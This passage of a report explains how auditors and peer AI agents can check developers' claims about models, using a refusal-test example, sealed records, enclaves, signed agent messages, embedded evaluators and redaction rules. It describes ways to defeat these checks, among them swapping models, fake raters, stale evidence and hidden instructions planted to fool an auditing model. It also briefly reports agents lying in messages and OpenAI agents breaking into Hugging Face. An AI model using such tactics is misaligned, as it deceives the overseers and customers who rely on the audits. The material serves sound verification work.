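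| A trusted copy of the model, and text from the service | *API-TAIL* | Another model writes some of the replies | A close relative of the claimed model |
| Commitments with every reply | IMMACULATE | The provider uses a cheaper model or lower precision on many requests | A provider willing to spend more in order to cheat |

An auditor with a trusted copy of the model should also ask the provider for the random seeds behind its replies. DiFR can then compare almost every token with the copy's output, which should make it much better at detecting a closely related model, but the provider has to cooperate.

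The auditor in the refusal test will rarely have the weights, but it can make access to token probabilities a condition of the certificate. It could then record a baseline during the test, repeat the one-token check every hour at almost no cost, and send 400 fresh harmful requests when the probabilities shift. The one-token check may miss a filter that acts only on harmful requests, and a developer could evade it by treating the letter "x" differently. The auditor should therefore also send a few disguised harmful requests at unpredictable times, even when the probabilities are steady.

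## Checks that one AI agent can make on another

Suppose an online shop's AI agent wants to hire another company's agent to answer customers. The second agent runs on the model from the refusal test, and its public profile cites the developer's 97% figure. The shop's agent is a peer, so the developer doesn't have to open sealed records for it or run a test in an enclave. The shop's agent may have only seconds to decide, and it may deal with hundreds of other agents the same day, most of them only once.

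The main power an agent has over another is to refuse to deal with it. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that if peers favour agents with certificates for desirable properties, developers have a reason to build such agents. A large developer loses almost nothing if one shop's agent refuses, so this pressure depends on many peers asking for the same certificates.

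Sometimes one agent can check another agent's work directly instead of relying on claims about that agent. Chan and colleagues give the example of a buyer who doesn't know how reliable a coding agent is but can run software to verify the code it delivers. This doesn't help with checking a refusal rate, because a failure appears only when a customer makes a harmful request, perhaps months later.

### The market for lemons

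Agents increasingly find each other through standard protocols. Under Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an agent publishes a card that lists its skills, and under Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), a server lists its tools. Both protocols describe how to send a request, but neither has a field for how often the answer is right. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) argues that this omission produces the kind of market the economist George Akerlof described in 1970, in which buyers can't tell good products from bad ones ("lemons").

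Suppose half the agents offering a service are right 92% of the time and the other half 55%, the two levels in Mittal's simulation, but all advertise the same skill. A caller who can't tell them apart expects 73.5% accuracy and pays accordingly. The reliable agents' owners spend more on models and testing but earn no more, so they either stop the extra spending or leave. Average accuracy then falls, callers pay less, and the best remaining providers face the same choice at a lower price. In the simulation, the share of providers investing in reliability fell from half to almost none within a few rounds.

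The result depends on callers not learning from experience, since a caller who notices bad work will usually go elsewhere. Mittal replies that callers don't notice, because language models often give wrong answers fluently and with no sign of doubt. This argument is more convincing for a wrong refusal rate than for code that fails to run, which a caller would notice.

A credential can stop the decline if it costs enough to fake. Let g be what a provider gains by passing as reliable, h what the credential costs a reliable provider, and c the extra cost to an unreliable one. Only reliable providers will get the credential if

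h ≤ g < h + c

If passing as reliable is worth $1,000 and an honest test costs $100, faking the test must cost more than $1,000 in total. If faking it cost $500, unreliable providers would buy the credential too, and callers could not use it to identify reliable ones.

Mittal proposes several ways to deter faking. An attester (a party that tests agents and signs the results) should publish a signed transcript of the whole test, with the random seed, so that others can reproduce it. Callers can then spot-check the attester by re-running some of its tests. The attester can also post a bond, which a harmed caller receives if a re-run shows that the attester inflated a result.

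Finally, callers can compare an attester's predictions with their own outcomes. Suppose an attester rates an agent at 92% and the agent gets 10 of a caller's 50 jobs wrong. An agent with a true rate of 92% would get 10 or more wrong less than 1% of the time, so the caller should trust that attester less. The same comparison can barely distinguish 97% from 95%, because the expected numbers of failures among 50 harmful requests are 1.5 and 2.5.

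Mittal concedes that a provider and an attester who collude still profit until callers have seen enough bad outcomes. Mittal also concedes that re-running tests costs money, that published transcripts expose invented results but not a subtly biased choice of tests, and that the remedies are much less effective if outputs are random or the test is private. The refusal test is private, so a peer can't reproduce its transcript and would need an enclave's attestation instead.

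Reputation also needs lasting identities. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes in its list of controls that an agent with a bad record can otherwise return under a new name. A bond is less vulnerable to this because whoever posts it has to pay before dealing.

The model also assumes that providers know how reliable they are, although Mittal describes most overclaiming as honest error by language models that misjudge themselves. A bond deters providers that knowingly lie, but it reduces honest errors only if the risk of losing the money persuades providers to test their agents first.

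Certificates can attract untrustworthy sellers. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. They cite evidence from Edelman in 2009 that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

### When a check is worth its cost

A peer should check a claim when

probability that the claim is false × chance of catching it × loss if it is false > cost of the check

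Suppose the shop's agent thinks there is a 2% chance that the 97% is false, and that relying on a false figure would cost the shop $500. If the developer agrees to open 100 of its 2,000 records, the detection probability is 87%. The check is then worth up to

0.02 × 0.87 × $500 = $8.70

or 8.7 cents per record. (The 2% here is the peer's doubt about the developer. It has nothing to do with the 2% of records that are false.)

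The rule compares checking with dealing unchecked, so it overstates the value of a check when the peer would do better to refuse the deal than to go ahead unchecked. Suppose an honest deal would earn the shop $20 and the chance of a false claim is 10%. The rule would justify spending $43.50 on a check. But dealing unchecked would lose $32 on average, so without a check the shop should refuse and earn nothing. With the check, it would earn $18 on average from honest sellers and lose $6.50 to false claims that the check missed, so the check is worth at most $11.50.

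False alarms lower the check's value further. If it wrongly fails one honest seller in 20, the shop in the 2% case loses another 98 cents of expected profit, which reduces the check's value from $8.70 to $7.72. A check is worth more with repeat business because it can cover several deals. Running the whole refusal test in an enclave would cost about $29 at the prices Schnabl and colleagues reported, which is too much for one such deal but reasonable for four.

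Many deals between agents are far smaller. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimated that agents on the Base blockchain had received a median of 70 cents each in total. At the same 2% and 87%, a loss of 70 cents justifies spending 1.2 cents, which is enough to verify a signature but not to run a substantial test. A peer that never tests small deals encourages cheating on them, so it should still test a few at random.

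### What current protocols let a peer verify

The most widely used of these systems is ERC-8004, a standard for public registries of agents on blockchains. Xiong and colleagues counted more than 170,000 registrations on three blockchains by 13 May 2026, though only 3% to 15% of the agents had a valid registration file listing a service to contact. An agent can look up another agent's identity and the feedback others have left about it. The standard also provides for a registry of independent checks, but there was no confirmed deployment of one by that date.

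*PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) describes Proof-Carrying Messages, a protocol in which a message carries evidence for its claims. Suppose agent A asks agent B to refund $120 and adds that a manager, Alice, approved refunds of up to $200. An ordinary signature proves only that A sent the message. A may be lying, mistaken, or following instructions that an attacker hid in a web page. In PCM, A's tool calls go through a signer, a separate service that A can't control, which records calls and approvals in an append-only log. A attaches the relevant records to its message, with Merkle proofs like those for a sealed test file, and B can check them offline in about a millisecond.

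B then marks each claim as proven, unproven or failed. A claim is proven only if someone other than A supplied the record behind it. If A ran software tests itself and reported a pass, the claim stays unproven even though the signer logged the report.

Ghosh built 926 messages from real software tests, web requests, file writes and approvals, and 712 of them contained lies. Receivers using PCM accepted 10 of the lies. Receivers using plain A2A, which checks nothing, accepted all 712, and those using models of six deployed protocols accepted between 504 and 712. The comparison favours PCM somewhat, because Ghosh chose the types of lie and used an earlier round of the benchmark to fix PCM. In that round, receivers accepted 23 of 687 lies. Some of those lies cited Alice's approval of a smaller refund as support for a larger one.

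All 10 remaining lies used stale evidence. In half of them, software tests passed, someone changed the code, the tests then failed, and the sender cited the earlier pass. The sender chooses which records to show, so it can prove that something happened but not that nothing has happened since. Ghosh advises receivers to reject evidence older than a certain age, and has designed a later version in which the sender must include every record since the event. Until that version is in use, a developer that failed the refusal test four times and passed once could show only the pass.

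PCM has no claim type for a benchmark score. A developer could write a test command that succeeds only if the model refuses at least 97% of requests, but B would still need to know what the test contained. B also has to trust the signer, because anyone who obtains the signer's key can forge the messages and their supporting records.

PCM gives evidence of what an agent did. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) proposes a way to check what an agent is running. The calling agent's organisation issues it a signed token that can list its approved model, tools and system prompt. Each request carries a signed report of what the agent is running now, and the receiver compares this report with the token. A match shows that the agent is running what its own organisation approved. The shop's agent would still have to compare that model with the one in the refusal test's attestation.

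Nguyen and Husain ran a simulation with 14 kinds of attack and five language models. Turning on all the checks raised the share of attacks stopped from 43% to 84% and took about 174 microseconds per request. The checks caught every swapped model, all of which had gone unnoticed without them. But the simulation ran every organisation in one process, where a program simply compared the running model with the approved one. It did not use the signed reports between organisations, which belong to a separate software package.

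Nguyen and Husain name several other gaps:

- The calling agent's host writes the report, so a dishonest host can falsify it.
- The simulation checked a request only on entry and did not check the agents it reached later. An approved agent could therefore pass the shop's customers to an unapproved one.
- Someone can delete the latest entries from the log without detection, because nothing records how long the log should be.
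- Two authorised agents that collude can look just like two that cooperate, so the system flags the pattern for review without blocking it.

*Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) considers a peer that relies on someone else's admission rules, such as a marketplace's. Kroehl's company, MolTrust, signs verdicts on whether an agent's proposed action is within its written permissions, and anyone can recompute a verdict from the evidence.

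A proposed extension would apply the same idea across a network. Its evidence would count only if at least 101 qualified participants in at least four independent groups had adopted the rules. No participant could hold more than 10% of the voting weight and no group more than 33%, and 31 days would have to pass without a valid veto. Anyone could download the data and repeat the calculation, though this would not reveal participants or vetoes missing from the data. Kroehl acknowledges that one organisation still runs the registry and that the defences against fake identities have not been tested under attack.

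| System | What exists | What nobody has yet shown |
|---|---|---|
| ERC-8004 | Public registries in use on three blockchains | Independent checks of agents' work through the registry |
| MolTrust | A live service since March 2026, with dozens of agents | The network-wide rules working outside a test network |
| PCM | Working software and a benchmark on one machine | Use between separate organisations |
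| ATI | A simulation and a separate software package | Attacks stopped between real organisations |
| Mittal's remedies | Proofs and a simulation with assumed numbers | An effect on a real market |

### Pooling results

Peers can split a test that is too large for any of them to run alone. If ten peers each send the model 40 fresh harmful requests, they send 400 in total, as many as the auditor used in the certification re-run. They must all test the same version with the same settings and scoring rule, and each must report its result whether or not it found failures.

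Suppose the true refusal rate is 95%. The ten peers should then find about 20 failures, enough to fail the model under the auditor's rule. But if the developer secretly runs three of the peers and those three report no failures, the seven honest peers find about 14, and the model passes with an apparent refusal rate of 96.5%.

Fake peers are easy to create where anyone can register. Xiong and colleagues found that at least 98.7% of the feedback on each of the three ERC-8004 blockchains came with no evidence that the reviewer had dealt with the agent. They flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers as probably coordinated, because they got their first funds from the same account as other reviewers. A shared funder is only indirect evidence of a common owner, but the largest groups also used the same scores and wording. Without the flagged reviews, 16% of rated agents on Ethereum, 78% on BNB Smart Chain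 and 87% on Base would have no feedback left.

Averaging makes manipulation easy. On a scale of 0 to 100, an agent with n ratings and an average of m can reach a target t by adding

n × (t − m) / (100 − t)

perfect ratings, rounded up. An agent with four ratings averaging 80 needs four more to reach 90, at a total cost of about one cent on Base. For the median agent, Xiong and colleagues found that one was enough. A median is harder to move, because an attacker has to control about half the ratings, but that is no great obstacle when each costs a fraction of a cent.

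It is safer to limit the total weight given to a group of unknown agents. *AgentValve* (2026), a proposal for authorising payments, does this by having agents extend limited trust to those they know. An attacker who creates a thousand identities behind one trusted agent still can't increase the trust that honest agents extend to that part of the network. The shop's agent could weight test reports in the same way.

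Copied reports can lead agents to count the same evidence twice, even when everyone is honest. In the certification re-run, 20 failures in 400 requests were enough to shift someone's odds from nine to one in the developer's favour to roughly even. If another agent forwards the same result and a peer counts it again, the peer will wrongly conclude that the odds are eleven to one against the developer. Each report should therefore carry the hash of the original transcript or attestation, so that receivers can recognise copies.

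Separate tests can also share errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven families judge how 1,000 pairs of sentences related to each other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391. For k judges with average correlation r, the number of independent votes they are worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never have all been wrong together. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) cautions that the ratio applies only to the models and tasks tested. But shared errors could easily arise in a pooled refusal test. If all ten peers use the same judge model and it mistakes half-answers for refusals,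 they will all undercount the failures.

The agent receiving the reports can also misjudge them. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models adopted another system's error more often when it matched an answer they already found plausible. The models also changed how much weight they gave a message based on its claimed source, even when nothing confirmed that source. It is therefore better for ordinary software to check signatures, remove duplicates and count the results before the language model reads any of the reports.

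## Deciding what to disclose, and to whom

If ten peers each send the developer 40 harmful requests, the developer has copies of all 400 and can train its next model to refuse them. A developer that opens sealed records also takes a risk, because the auditor sees requests and replies the developer wanted to keep private. Both sides therefore have reasons to reveal less, but revealing less usually weakens the check.

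### What each side can lose

A developer has the most to lose from a leak of its weights, but leaked training data and methods could also help a competitor catch up. Even the records of the refusal test are sensitive, because at least 60 of them contain harmful help. A sample of 143 records would include about four of those.

The auditor's requests take work to write and lose much of their value once developers have seen them. Its rule for ranking suspicious records needs to stay secret even after the audit, because the developer could use it to prepare for the next one.

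But if the developer reveals nothing except its totals, all the auditor can check is that 1,940 divided by 2,000 is 97%.

The table compares the main methods, as applied to the refusal test.

| Method | What it reveals, and to whom | What the parties must trust | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading sampled records | The sampled requests and replies, to the auditor | That the model wrote the replies | Low: a few hours of reading |
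| Replaying sampled replies in an enclave | A pass or fail, to the auditor | The chip maker and the replay program | Moderate: 12.5 seconds per block for an 8-billion-parameter model |
| Opening paths through the computation | About 1% of a 7-billion-parameter model's weights per 100 replies, to the auditor | The published commitment to the weights, and that a cheat would alter many activations | Very low: milliseconds per path |
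| Zero-knowledge proof | Only the statement it proves, to anyone | The mathematics and the set-up of the proof system | Very high: over 13 minutes per token for a 13-billion-parameter model |
| Delegate with the weights | Weights, records and seeds, to the delegate; a verdict, to everyone else | The delegate's honesty and security | Low: less than generating the replies again |
| Certification re-run | New requests, to the developer; new replies, to the auditor | That the service treats the auditor like a customer | Moderate: at least 400 requests to write and grade |
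| Attested test in an enclave | Hashes and the total, to anyone | The chip maker and whoever approved the test program | Moderate: about $29 and three days on an ordinary processor |
| Test for model substitution | Probe requests, to the provider; text or token probabilities, to the auditor | The baseline or the trusted copy | Very low: usually cents |
| Signed messages between agents | Selected log entries, to the receiving agent | The signer, and that nothing relevant has happened since | Very low: about a millisecond |

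A zero-knowledge proof would suit both sides best, but producing one for a large model takes far too long. The practical methods that hide the most require both sides to trust a chip maker or a delegate. A developer and an auditor who can't agree on a third party to trust will have to show each other more.

### How small disclosures add up

An audit of 143 records opens about 7% of the file. That seems modest, but a second auditor, a regulator and an insurer may each want a sample of their own. After n audits with independent draws, the expected share of records that somebody has opened is

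1 − (1 − 143/2,000)ⁿ

| Independent audits | Share of records that somebody has opened | Chance that every audit misses all 40 false records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 5% |
| 2 | 14% | 0.25% |
| 3 | 20% | 0.012% |
| 5 | 31% | About 1 in 3 million |
| 10 | 52% | About 1 in 10 trillion |

Ten audits together disclose about 1,050 of the 2,000 records. Each auditor holds only 143, but someone could obtain more if the auditors pooled their records or a thief stole from several of them. Anyone who trusts the earlier audits gains almost no further evidence from the later ones. Alternatively, all the auditors could examine the same 143 records, chosen with public randomness. This would limit disclosure to 7% of the records, but the chance of missing every false record would stay at 5%. Having all the auditors examine the same two random samples looks like a reasonable compromise.

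Leaked weights are a worse problem than leaked requests, because a developer can write new requests but can't replace its weights without more training. Opening one path for each of 143 replies would reveal about 1.6% of a 7-billion-parameter model. Ten such audits would reveal about 15%.

The auditor's requests leak in the same way. An auditor who repeats the certification test every month with 400 requests drawn at random from a secret pool of 2,000 will have shown the developer about 89% of the pool after ten months. If the auditor never reuses a request, the pool runs out after five months.

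### Ways to reveal less

The simplest remedy is to retire every request that somebody has seen and write a new one of similar difficulty. This does not help with a file that the developer has already sealed, but it stops the damage from carrying over to the next test. The auditor can usually publish the retired requests, so that outsiders can judge whether the test was hard enough.

Salts protect unopened records only if each record has its own salt. If all the records shared one salt, opening a single record would reveal it, and the auditor could then test guesses about the other 1,999, for example by trying every prompt on a public list. The developer can also commit separately to the request, the reply and the verdict, and open only the part needed to answer a question.

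A trusted delegate can reduce the number of people who see the records. Ten interested parties could send their questions to one institute, which reads the records once and answers each party. However, the institute then holds enough information to do serious damage if it is careless, and a mistake could make all ten answers wrong.

The delegate or auditor can also report only a verdict, but a bare "pass" leaves out the number of failures, which can change which refusal rate the result favors. Suppose an auditor sends 400 fresh requests and announces only that the model passed, meaning that it gave harmful help at most 18 times. A pass is about 2.5 times as likely at a true refusal rate of 97% as at 95%. Exactly 10 failures would be 20 times as likely at 97%, but exactly 18, which is still a pass, would be more than three times as likely at 95%. Publishing the count reveals none of the requests,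 so the auditor should normally include it.

The two sides need to limit the number of questions as well as the length of each answer, because many short answers can together reveal a lot. For example, twenty well-chosen yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one item from a million.

### An auditor in a box

A 2026 proposal known as an "auditor in a box" replaces the human delegate with an open-weight language model running inside an enclave. It works as follows:

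1. The developer and the auditor write a plan that specifies the inputs, the code, every prompt for the model and the form of the output. Both sign it.
2. They verify the enclave's attestation and send it their private data, encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
3. The model reads the data and answers the questions in the plan.
4. An ordinary program releases the answer only if it has the agreed form, such as a single yes or no.

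The last step limits how much information a run can leak. A run with a yes-or-no output can release only one bit, whatever the model does.

For the refusal test, the enclave could first recompute the Merkle root to confirm it has the sealed file, then compare every reply with its verdict. If the model misjudges one record in 200, it would flag about ten records in an honest file, and about 50 if the developer had changed 40 verdicts. The plan could therefore set the limit at 20 mismatches. If the model's errors are independent, an honest file would exceed that limit less than 0.2% of the time, and the altered file would almost always exceed it. Checking all 2,000 records with an error-prone model would thus work better than checking 143 perfectly, and no outsider would see any of the replies. The check would still miss replies that the developer had rewritten to match the verdicts.

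The proposal lets honest developers appeal when the model wrongly flags them. They can submit further evidence or a revised question, which the enclave evaluates under rules both sides have signed. A public ledger lists successful and failed appeals, so others can see if a developer keeps trying variations until one passes.

Hidden instructions in the data are harder to deal with. The developer could plant text in its replies that makes the model classify them as refusals, and because the model is open, it could test that text on its own copy first. If the auditor supplied a secret model instead, the developer couldn't test the text in advance, but the model's one-bit output might reveal something else, such as whether the developer uses a particular training technique. Taking a majority vote among models from several suppliers would make such a leak harder.

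The designers have built a prototype that runs in a real enclave, but they describe it as basic and are still looking for people to try it on a real problem. The box can check only what the developer puts into it, so it can confirm that one file is clean but not that the developer has no other file. The designers therefore suggest that a human evaluator work inside the company for a while, decide which questions matter, and connect the box to the company's real systems. The box might then release one bit a week, and the evaluator would return occasionally to check that it was still connected.

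### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that describe how much an auditor had to take on trust. Auditors are meant to get more access at higher levels, which may include model internals, training processes, records of how the company allocates computing power, governance records and staff interviews.

| Level | Access and reliance on the company | Status in January 2026 |
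|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mainly assesses one system | The best existing practice, recommended as a baseline |
| AAL-2 | The auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at the company as a whole | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | The auditor takes still less for granted, across the company's systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
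| AAL-4 | The auditor can rule out deception large enough to matter | Not yet feasible |

At the first level, an auditor of the refusal test could check the records but would have to accept the developer's word that the developer ran the test only once. At the second level, the auditor could also ask the engineers and look for other runs in the computing records. The fourth level would require showing that no hidden runs took place anywhere, which nobody knows how to do for a test this small.

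A certificate should therefore state its level. Otherwise a customer can't tell whether "independently audited" means that somebody examined the company's systems or read its paperwork.

### How much access is enough?

In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether AI models deceive their developers, argues that external evaluators need access equivalent to an employee's. It says they have often seen only the final version of a model, shortly before release, though a model can do damage inside the company long before then. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model. Apollo Research adds that testing the final version could not have caught the problem that led OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face in July 2026, because it arose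 much earlier in development.

Reading the underlying evidence can also expose ordinary mistakes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a "no". It judged the evidence in the report inadequate and agreed with Anthropic's conclusion only because of later evidence from elsewhere.

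The developers' objections are also serious. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Every evaluator that holds such information is another target for thieves. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March 2026, and in May tried to reach internal data through a part of its system that it had exposed by mistake. The attempt in May failed, and METR believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information. It still called both near-misses and increased its spending on security. If ten evaluators each had a 2% chance of a serious leak in a year, the chance of at least one would be 18%.

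These risks are a reason to bring the evaluator to the data. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests letting part of the audit team see the most sensitive material on the company's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. An evaluator who works on the developer's machines doesn't need to take copies away, but the developer may be able to see which files the evaluator opens.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) raises a different objection to relying on private auditors. The science of how people might lose control of AI is so immature that companies rarely make standard claims an auditor could confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. If an auditor's judgment rests on secret evidence, other researchers can't use that evidence to develop better standards. This matters a good deal for a statement such as "the risk is low", but less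 for the refusal test, where the two sides can define the claim precisely and count refusals.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require some redactions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions.

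OpenAI followed in November with agreements for narrower projects. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies the internal workings of models). The assessors can publish their findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the agreements in more detail. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo Research's publication terms.

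| | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months, with six staff | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records, and some researchers | A handful of models, including at least one for internal use only, with selected tests and past transcripts |
| Redactions | OpenAI may request them for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI sees the report in advance and may request them for non-public information |
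| Other limits on publication | Nothing learned from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research establishes it independently | No results about models for internal use only |
| What the evaluator may disclose about the limits | How redactions, or OpenAI's refusal to confirm something, affect the conclusions | What access it requested, what OpenAI refused, and whether the restrictions affected the conclusions |

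OpenAI calls its formal confirmation of what employees have told an assessor an "attestation", but this is a company's statement and involves no enclave.

Transluce is not taking payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce can take disagreements to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full, unredacted findings. The committee has authority over the company, so it can act on findings that the public can't see.

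In one of the other two projects, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within that run. In the other, Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers improve safety, which Mowshowitz compares to contract work.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce acknowledges that its access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo Research's team, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such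 assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

The rule about employees could matter a good deal in the refusal test. An engineer might be the only person willing to tell an evaluator that the developer had run the test 20 times, and might not want the developer present for that conversation. The evaluator could then publish this only if the developer confirmed it or a log of the runs still existed.

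### What a redaction does to the conclusion

Whether the auditor saw the missing material makes a large difference. Suppose the developer refuses to open three of the 143 sampled records, citing confidentiality, and the auditor accepts this. If 40 of the 2,000 records are false, the sample contains three or fewer of them 68% of the time, so three refusals would usually hide them all. The chance of detection falls from 95% to 32%. A reader should treat the unopened records as failures, or at least treat the check as much weaker.

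If the auditor read all 143 records and the developer removed three from the published report, the detection probability is still 95%, but the reader has to trust the auditor about those three.

Real redactions can be far more extensive. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the information could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had used its redaction rights, and describe in general terms what was missing.

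Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at METR and Anthropic were unsure how to weigh it. Readers can conclude that informed outsiders saw the evidence and reached a certain view, but readers can't judge whether they would have agreed. This matters more for such ambiguous evidence than it would for a count of refusals.

If an evaluator has the right to disclose that important information was redacted, readers also learn something when it reports no such redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to METR's conclusions except where the report noted it. Without the right to make such a statement, an evaluator might have to publish a heavily redacted report that looks complete. An evaluator who has seen the original can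 also assess the redactions. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, its criteria included the scope of the redactions and whether it agreed with the stated reasons for them.

A developer can also mislead readers through its choice of words, without redacting anything. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of an August 2026 report in which Anthropic estimated how much AI was speeding up its research. The public version put the effect at "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public wording was consistent with the central estimate but hid how close it was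 to two and how uncertain it was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on the private version, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Delaying publication can be reasonable if a report describes a weakness that attackers could use before the developer fixes it. But if the developer changes its system prompt every few weeks, a report on the refusal test published three months late may describe a system that customers can no longer use. The agreement should set a maximum delay, and the published report should give the date of the test.

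The auditor can also publish a salted commitment to the full report alongside the redacted one. A regulator or court that later obtains the full report can use the commitment to check that nobody has changed it since.

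## Reopening archived commitments after a suspicious event

A court that obtains an audit report years later can check it against a commitment only if somebody has kept the report's salt. The developer should also have to keep all 2,000 records of the refusal test. The first audit opens 143 of them, and the developer may want to delete the other 1,857 once the auditor has left, but a later event can give the auditor reason to check particular records.

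Take a variant of the example in which the developer falsified only four records. A tenth of the requests, 200 in all, concern computer hacking. The model gave harmful help on six of these, and the developer rewrote four of the six replies as refusals. This raises the overall refusal rate by only 0.2 percentage points, but it cuts the reported failures on hacking from six to two. A random sample of 143 records misses all four with probability

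C(1,996, 143) / C(2,000, 143) ≈ 0.74

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the auditor would have had to check more than 1,050 records. Suppose that eight months later, police find that a criminal gang used the model to help write malware. The auditor can then open the 200 hacking records and leave most of the others closed.

Keeping records takes much less work than checking them. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the whole file takes up less than 2 GB, including the activations needed for a replay. At the speed of AFTUNE's enclave, replaying every block of the 143 sampled replies takes about four hours, and replaying all 2,000 replies would take 56 hours. If one file in ten ever needs reopening, and each reopening takes about 330 further checks, the average is 33 checks per file, compared with 1,857 for checking everything at the outset.

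The records of a training run are larger, but there too it makes sense to record more than anyone checks. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) commit to a short mathematical summary of the model's weights at every training step and replay only a random share of the steps. On a model with 2 billion parameters, training with recording took at most 1.19 times as long as ordinary training and 1.11 times the memory. Replaying every step would roughly double the computation. But they replay steps during training, so the system can discard the full state behind most steps. An archive for later replays would also need regular checkpoints, which take up far more space than the summaries.

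Checking methods also improve with time. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya proposes a design for treaties between rival states that separates capturing evidence from evaluating it. Simple devices on the network cables hash everything that enters or leaves the monitored servers. The other state receives only the hashes, and the servers' owner keeps the data. The other state can later pick some hashes, and the owner must then feed the matching data into isolated computers inside its own facility. Each side examines the data on a machine it trusts, and a verdict leaves the building only if the machines agree.

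The capturing device only has to compute hashes, so both sides can keep it simple enough to inspect. The evaluation software can be complicated, and either side can improve it years after the capture. A cheater would therefore have to anticipate what future software might detect. Cankaya presents the design as a working draft and asks experts to find its mistakes.

### What to keep

| What to keep | In the refusal test | What the auditor cannot do without it |
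|---|---|---|
| Commitments | The root and the 2,000 commitments, with a copy of the root outside the company | Show that nobody has changed the file |
| Openings and salts | Every request, reply, verdict and seed, with its salt | Read a record or confirm that it is genuine |
| Index | The category of each request | Find the records an event points to |
| Model snapshot | Weights, tokenizer, system prompt and filters | Run the model again |
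| Software environment | Code, libraries, drivers, type of chip, number format and tolerance | Tell a rounding difference from a false record |
| Keys and their status | Public keys, their owners and dates of validity, and any revocations | Decide whether a signature was valid when somebody made it |
| Rules | The scoring rule and pass rule in force at the time | Judge the test by the standard the developer agreed to |

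The salts are the easiest of these to lose. At 32 bytes each, all 2,000 take up 64 kilobytes. If the developer loses them, the auditor can no longer match any reply to its commitment, even if the text survives. If only the hashes survive, the auditor can't learn what any reply contained, and can't confirm a copy found later without the salts.

The index also needs checking, because a developer that expected questions about hacking could file its four false records under "other". If the auditor has the requests, it should assign the categories itself. Otherwise, it should at least have the developer seal the categories with the records.

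A key's status can change after it signs a seal. Suppose the developer signed the seal in January and revoked the key in June after a theft. If the archive lists the key only as "revoked", the auditor can't tell whether to accept the January signature. Alshammari and Bahsi (2026), in *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging*, recommend keeping every old public key with its period of validity, a dated record of who held it, and the time from which any revocation took effect. They also warn that a time supplied by the signer isn't independent evidence of when something happened. A thief with the stolen key could write "January" on a seal made in July, so the auditor also needs the date an outside log received the root.

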